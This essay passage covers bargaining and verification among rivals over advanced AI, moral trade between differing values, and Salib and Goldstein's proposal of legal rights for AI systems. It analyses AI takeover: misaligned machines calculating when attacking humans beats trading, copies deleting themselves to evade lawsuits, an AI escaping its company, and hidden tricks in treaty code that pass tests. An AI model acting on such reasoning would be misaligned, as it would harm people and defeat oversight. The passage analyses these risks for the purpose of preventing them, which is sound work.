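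How large the deposit must be depends on how often inspectors catch cheats. If a country would gain 100 units by cheating, has a 50 per cent chance of being caught, and would keep the gain even then, the deposit has to exceed 200 units to deter it. Deposits could work for fishing or emissions. They are much less promising for a technology that might let its owner dominate the world, because no country could afford a large enough deposit and the winner could take the money back.

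Better verification would help prevent bluffing as well as cheating. Cryptographers have developed zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A government might one day use such a proof to show that its nuclear forces could survive an attack, without revealing where they are. Reliable lie detectors could let leaders show they were serious. But Assadi warns against being confident that technology will favour openness, since it might improve deception instead.

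He also describes Bostrom and Shulman's proposal that rivals jointly build robots to enforce their agreement, much like the treaty-enforcing AI that Finnveden and colleagues suggest. Each side would need to be sure that the other's engineers had hidden nothing in the design.

The Underhanded C Contest, a programming competition, suggests how hard that could be. Contestants write code that looks innocent but does something malicious. In 2015 the organiser, Scott Craver of Binghamton University, worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a group that campaigns to reduce nuclear dangers. According to NTI's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, the winner was Linus Åkesson, a programmer from Lund, Sweden.

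In the contest's scenario, two countries had agreed to dismantle warheads. To protect military secrets, a computer would compare measurements of each object with those of a real warhead and report only "yes" or "no". Contestants had to write a program that worked properly in tests but accepted fakes during real inspections. Åkesson's program changed how many bytes of data it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. A country that got this program into the inspection equipment could have claimed credit for destroying fakes while keeping its weapons.

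The judges knew that every entry contained a trick, so the contest doesn't show how often inspectors would miss one. Assadi notes that Åkesson's method might also have failed in a programming language that lets people prove mathematically what a program does. But people can still misunderstand what they have proved. A robot able to enforce a treaty would also be far more complicated than a program that compares two sets of measurements.

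Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid these problems by reading each other's code. Assadi isn't convinced, because if future systems resemble today's neural networks, they may learn little more from each other's code than we learn about a politician's intentions from a brain scan.

### Trade between moral views

So far the parties have wanted the same prize. When they want different things, an agreement can give both of them much more than a compromise on a single issue can. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one of its examples, Victoria is a vegetarian for the sake of animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Neither would have done this for the other's cause alone, but both now think the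 world is better.

People on opposite sides of a dispute can still trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a group that opposes gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that supports it. Since their gifts would largely cancel out, they agree to give all $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both like. The deal can still work if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each would then see the original plan as worth only $500 to their own cause. They would both prefer the trade if they think a dollar given to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar given to their own side.

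In *Counterfactual Trust*, the blogger jefftk (2014) raises the problem of trust. Victoria has to believe both that Paul will give up meat and that he wouldn't have given it up anyway. The second kind of trust matters more as such deals become common, because people might pretend to support causes in order to get something in return for dropping them.

Suppose two groups each own half of the resources near Earth and half of those in distant galaxies. One group values only the nearby resources, because it wants to live in familiar places, and the other values only the distant ones. Each group starts with half of what it wants and can get the rest by trading away the half it doesn't value. The table compares this with two cases in which equal groups want to use the same resources.

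| What the two groups want | What each achieves alone | What each achieves after the best trade |
|---|---|---|
| One wants only nearby resources, the other only distant ones | 50% | 100% |
| One wants happy lives, the other wise ones, and a mixed society would be 80% as good by each standard | 50% | 80% |
| Each wants everything devoted to its own god | 50% | 50% |

The groups in the last row have similar values, since both care most about worship, but this doesn't help them trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill make the same point in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, using an example in which two believers would each find an environmentalist a better trading partner than the other believer.

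Trade can also help a small minority. If the group that valued distant galaxies began with only 1 per cent of everything, it could trade its nearby resources for some or all of the distant ones, which the majority didn't value. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine most people turning the Milky Way into a pleasant, familiar kind of society, while a smaller group fills every other galaxy within reach with as much happiness as possible. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts people who want the future to stay recognisably human with people who want worthy successors very different from us, and suggests the two groups might compromise. Dividing the territory might suit both if the successors left the human part alone.

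The timing of the bargain also matters. People might now settle for a share of space that meets all their ordinary wants. Once they are extremely rich, those wants will be satisfied, and they may care mainly about things they always want more of. An early agreement could therefore leave more for everyone else.

Governments signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, before anyone had landed on the Moon. It forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but it doesn't clearly settle who owns material taken from an asteroid. In 2015 the United States decided that its citizens could keep what they extracted. Any country can leave the treaty with a year's notice, and a country that became able to settle other stars before its rivals would have much more reason to leave than any country has had so far.

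### When compromise would produce a good future

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether trade could produce a future at least half as valuable as the best feasible one, even if most people never tried to do what was morally best. They suppose that a minority, which might hold as little as a millionth of all power, does try and has the right view of what is best. This minority would need to find trading partners and make lasting agreements. They think superintelligent advisers could help by searching for deals and writing unbreakable contracts.

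The result would depend heavily on which view was right. If a fairly small share of resources could achieve nearly everything that mattered on that view, the minority could probably buy that share. But some views are linear, meaning that twice the resources are always worth twice as much. Two groups with different linear views would usually have little to offer each other, like the two sets of believers. A minority with a linear view would therefore achieve little more than its original share allowed.

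That share could be larger than it sounds, because most people today don't have linear preferences about the whole universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in 100 were altruistic in the relevant way, these altruists might make up about a tenth of everyone with linear preferences. But more people might develop linear preferences as they grew richer, and the altruists would have to agree with one another.

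Threats could undo much of the good that trade achieved. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he agrees, she spends the resources on things he thinks worthless. If he refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob would probably have preferred a world without Alice, which isn't true of Victoria and Paul.

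Carrying out even a few threats could greatly reduce the value of the future. Suppose 90 per cent of resources go to good things and 1 per cent to carrying out threats. If a unit spent on threats does 50 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good, the total value falls from 90 to 40. If it does 90 times as much harm, the total falls to zero. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that preventing such threats could be worth a considerable sacrifice, but they aren't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably did so. People who hold the right moral view might also be unwilling to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people who are willing.

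Concentrated power is another obstacle, because there might then be nobody to bargain for the right view. If one person in 1,000 held it, about eight million people would hold it today, but a group of ten rulers chosen at random would have only about a 1 per cent chance of including one of them. Real rulers aren't chosen at random, and people who fight their way to power may be less likely than average to hold the right view.

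Spreading power widely wouldn't be enough if a majority could forbid what a minority valued. Voters who cared little about happy digital minds might ban them for reasons of taste, and the minority couldn't trade for permission. People also vote to show loyalty to a group. Some views can be satisfied with very few resources, so Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest making sure that each of these gets a small share. This wouldn't require anyone to know which view was right.

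### Bargaining with machines

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein apply the same kind of reasoning to machines in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They consider AI systems that can carry out long-term plans and have goals people don't share. They argue that, by default, humans and these systems would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, though both would be better off at peace.

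To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the two sides each get 3 if they leave each other alone. If one makes a surprise attack, it gets 4 and the victim gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Each side does better by attacking, whether its opponent is peaceful (4 instead of 3) or hostile (1 instead of 0), so both attack and each gets 1.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. They think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one many countries give animals, would have little effect on human safety. Economic rights would let humans and AI systems make many small, mutually beneficial trades, and the gains from continuing to trade could exceed anything either side could win by fighting.

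Repeated dealings alone wouldn't achieve this. Fearon observes that repetition can't keep the peace between his gunslingers, because the victim of a successful ambush never gets a chance to retaliate. Trade has to make peace worth more than a successful surprise attack. Suppose the machines could seize 100 units of human property at no risk, but would lose trade worth 8 units a year. If they discount future income by 5 per cent a year, that trade is worth about 160 units to them, so they keep the peace. If trade falls to 4 units a year, it is worth about 80, so they attack.

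The proposal therefore depends on people continuing to have something valuable to sell. The theory of comparative advantage implies that a less productive party can still gain from trade, but not that it will earn enough to live on. If a machine that costs £1 an hour to run writes ten reports in that time, nobody will pay a person more than about 10p for a report of the same quality. Salib and Goldstein's argument is strongest for the period when machines are capable enough to be dangerous but still need people to run power stations and repair equipment.

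Ownership could also shorten that period, because machines that could buy land, servers and robots would depend less on human help. In Lo and Zhao's model, alignment can disappear well before this dependence ends. Carlsmith's doubt that property law would keep protecting humans applies here too. People could also break the bargain by repealing the machines' rights or confiscating their savings while people were still stronger. Machines that foresaw this would have little reason to rely on a contract.

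The law would also have to decide who the other party was. If a system signs a contract and then makes a thousand copies of itself, it isn't obvious which of them owes the money. A copy that caused damage could also delete itself before anyone sued. A deposit would help with ordinary debts, but not with a system that intended to take over the court responsible for enforcing them.

These objections are strong against relying on rights for permanent safety, but weaker against using limited agreements during the transition. A company could promise an AI system some resources if it revealed that its goals differed from those its developers intended. This might be worthwhile even if the system accepted only occasionally, but the company would need a record of keeping such promises.

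### Two agreements in September 2026

Negotiators produced two agreements about advanced AI within a week in September 2026. On 25 September, after President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day. The two governments planned another exchange by November.

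The incident channel deals with one of the problems Fearon identified. If an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, a quick explanation might persuade China that the attack wasn't deliberate. But officials would have a reason to describe a deliberate attack as an accident, so the channel would be much more useful if each side could check the other's account. The dialogue didn't commit either country to building anything more slowly.

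On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*.

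Auditors could help the companies learn whether their rivals were being careful, which would make restraint easier for companies that already want it. But the accord does little to hold companies to their commitments, because a company that withdrew would lose no deposit and face no legal penalty. The limits on AI development that Amodei and Pachocki proposed in November would need stronger enforcement than the accord provides.

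Both agreements are evidence that rivals can negotiate about superintelligence before anyone has built it, but they don't show whether rivals would keep to terms that meant giving up a decisive lead.

### Who is "we"?

Six companies and two governments took part in these negotiations, though the results could affect everyone. In *Whose future?*, a 2025 article on long-term policy, Böhnert objects to writers on the subject describing what "we" know, face and may lose. The word suggests that humanity is a single actor with one set of problems, and it conceals differences in wealth, culture and legal status. It also favours the people whose idea of the future already dominates. Böhnert notes that for many Native Americans the destruction of a society is a historical event with continuing effects, whereas others discuss it as a future risk.

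Inviting more people doesn't necessarily solve this. Critics of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the body that assesses climate science for governments, say it has neglected Indigenous knowledge and often included local communities only symbolically. *Anticipatory alignment work*, by Smolka, Neudert and colleagues, describes a similar problem at NeuroSys, a publicly funded German project that develops computer chips inspired by the brain. Some of the researchers worked inside the project and ran workshops where scientists, companies and regional organisations imagined different futures for the technology.

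The workshops produced alternatives, including futures centred on science, society and the region, but members of the project then gave priority to one driven by technology. Some assumed that local residents would accept a chip factory if a manufacturer decided to build one. Others wanted to talk to the public, partly to prevent protests. When the organisers asked participants what they would do to bring about the future they preferred, nobody volunteered to lead. One recalled people describing themselves as "just a small cog".

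The researchers studied only one project and were part of what they studied, but it shows how people can take part in a discussion without affecting the decision. Smolka and colleagues recommend repeating such exercises and exploring disagreements instead of steering participants towards a consensus. That would make unpopular views harder to overlook, but it wouldn't give anyone the power to refuse.

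In Fearon's model, a party that can neither win a fight nor inflict losses on the other side gets nothing, however good its arguments are. Residents who oppose a chip factory can at least vote against the politicians who subsidise it. People not yet born and minds not yet built have no such power, so they depend on someone in the negotiation being willing to give something up for them.
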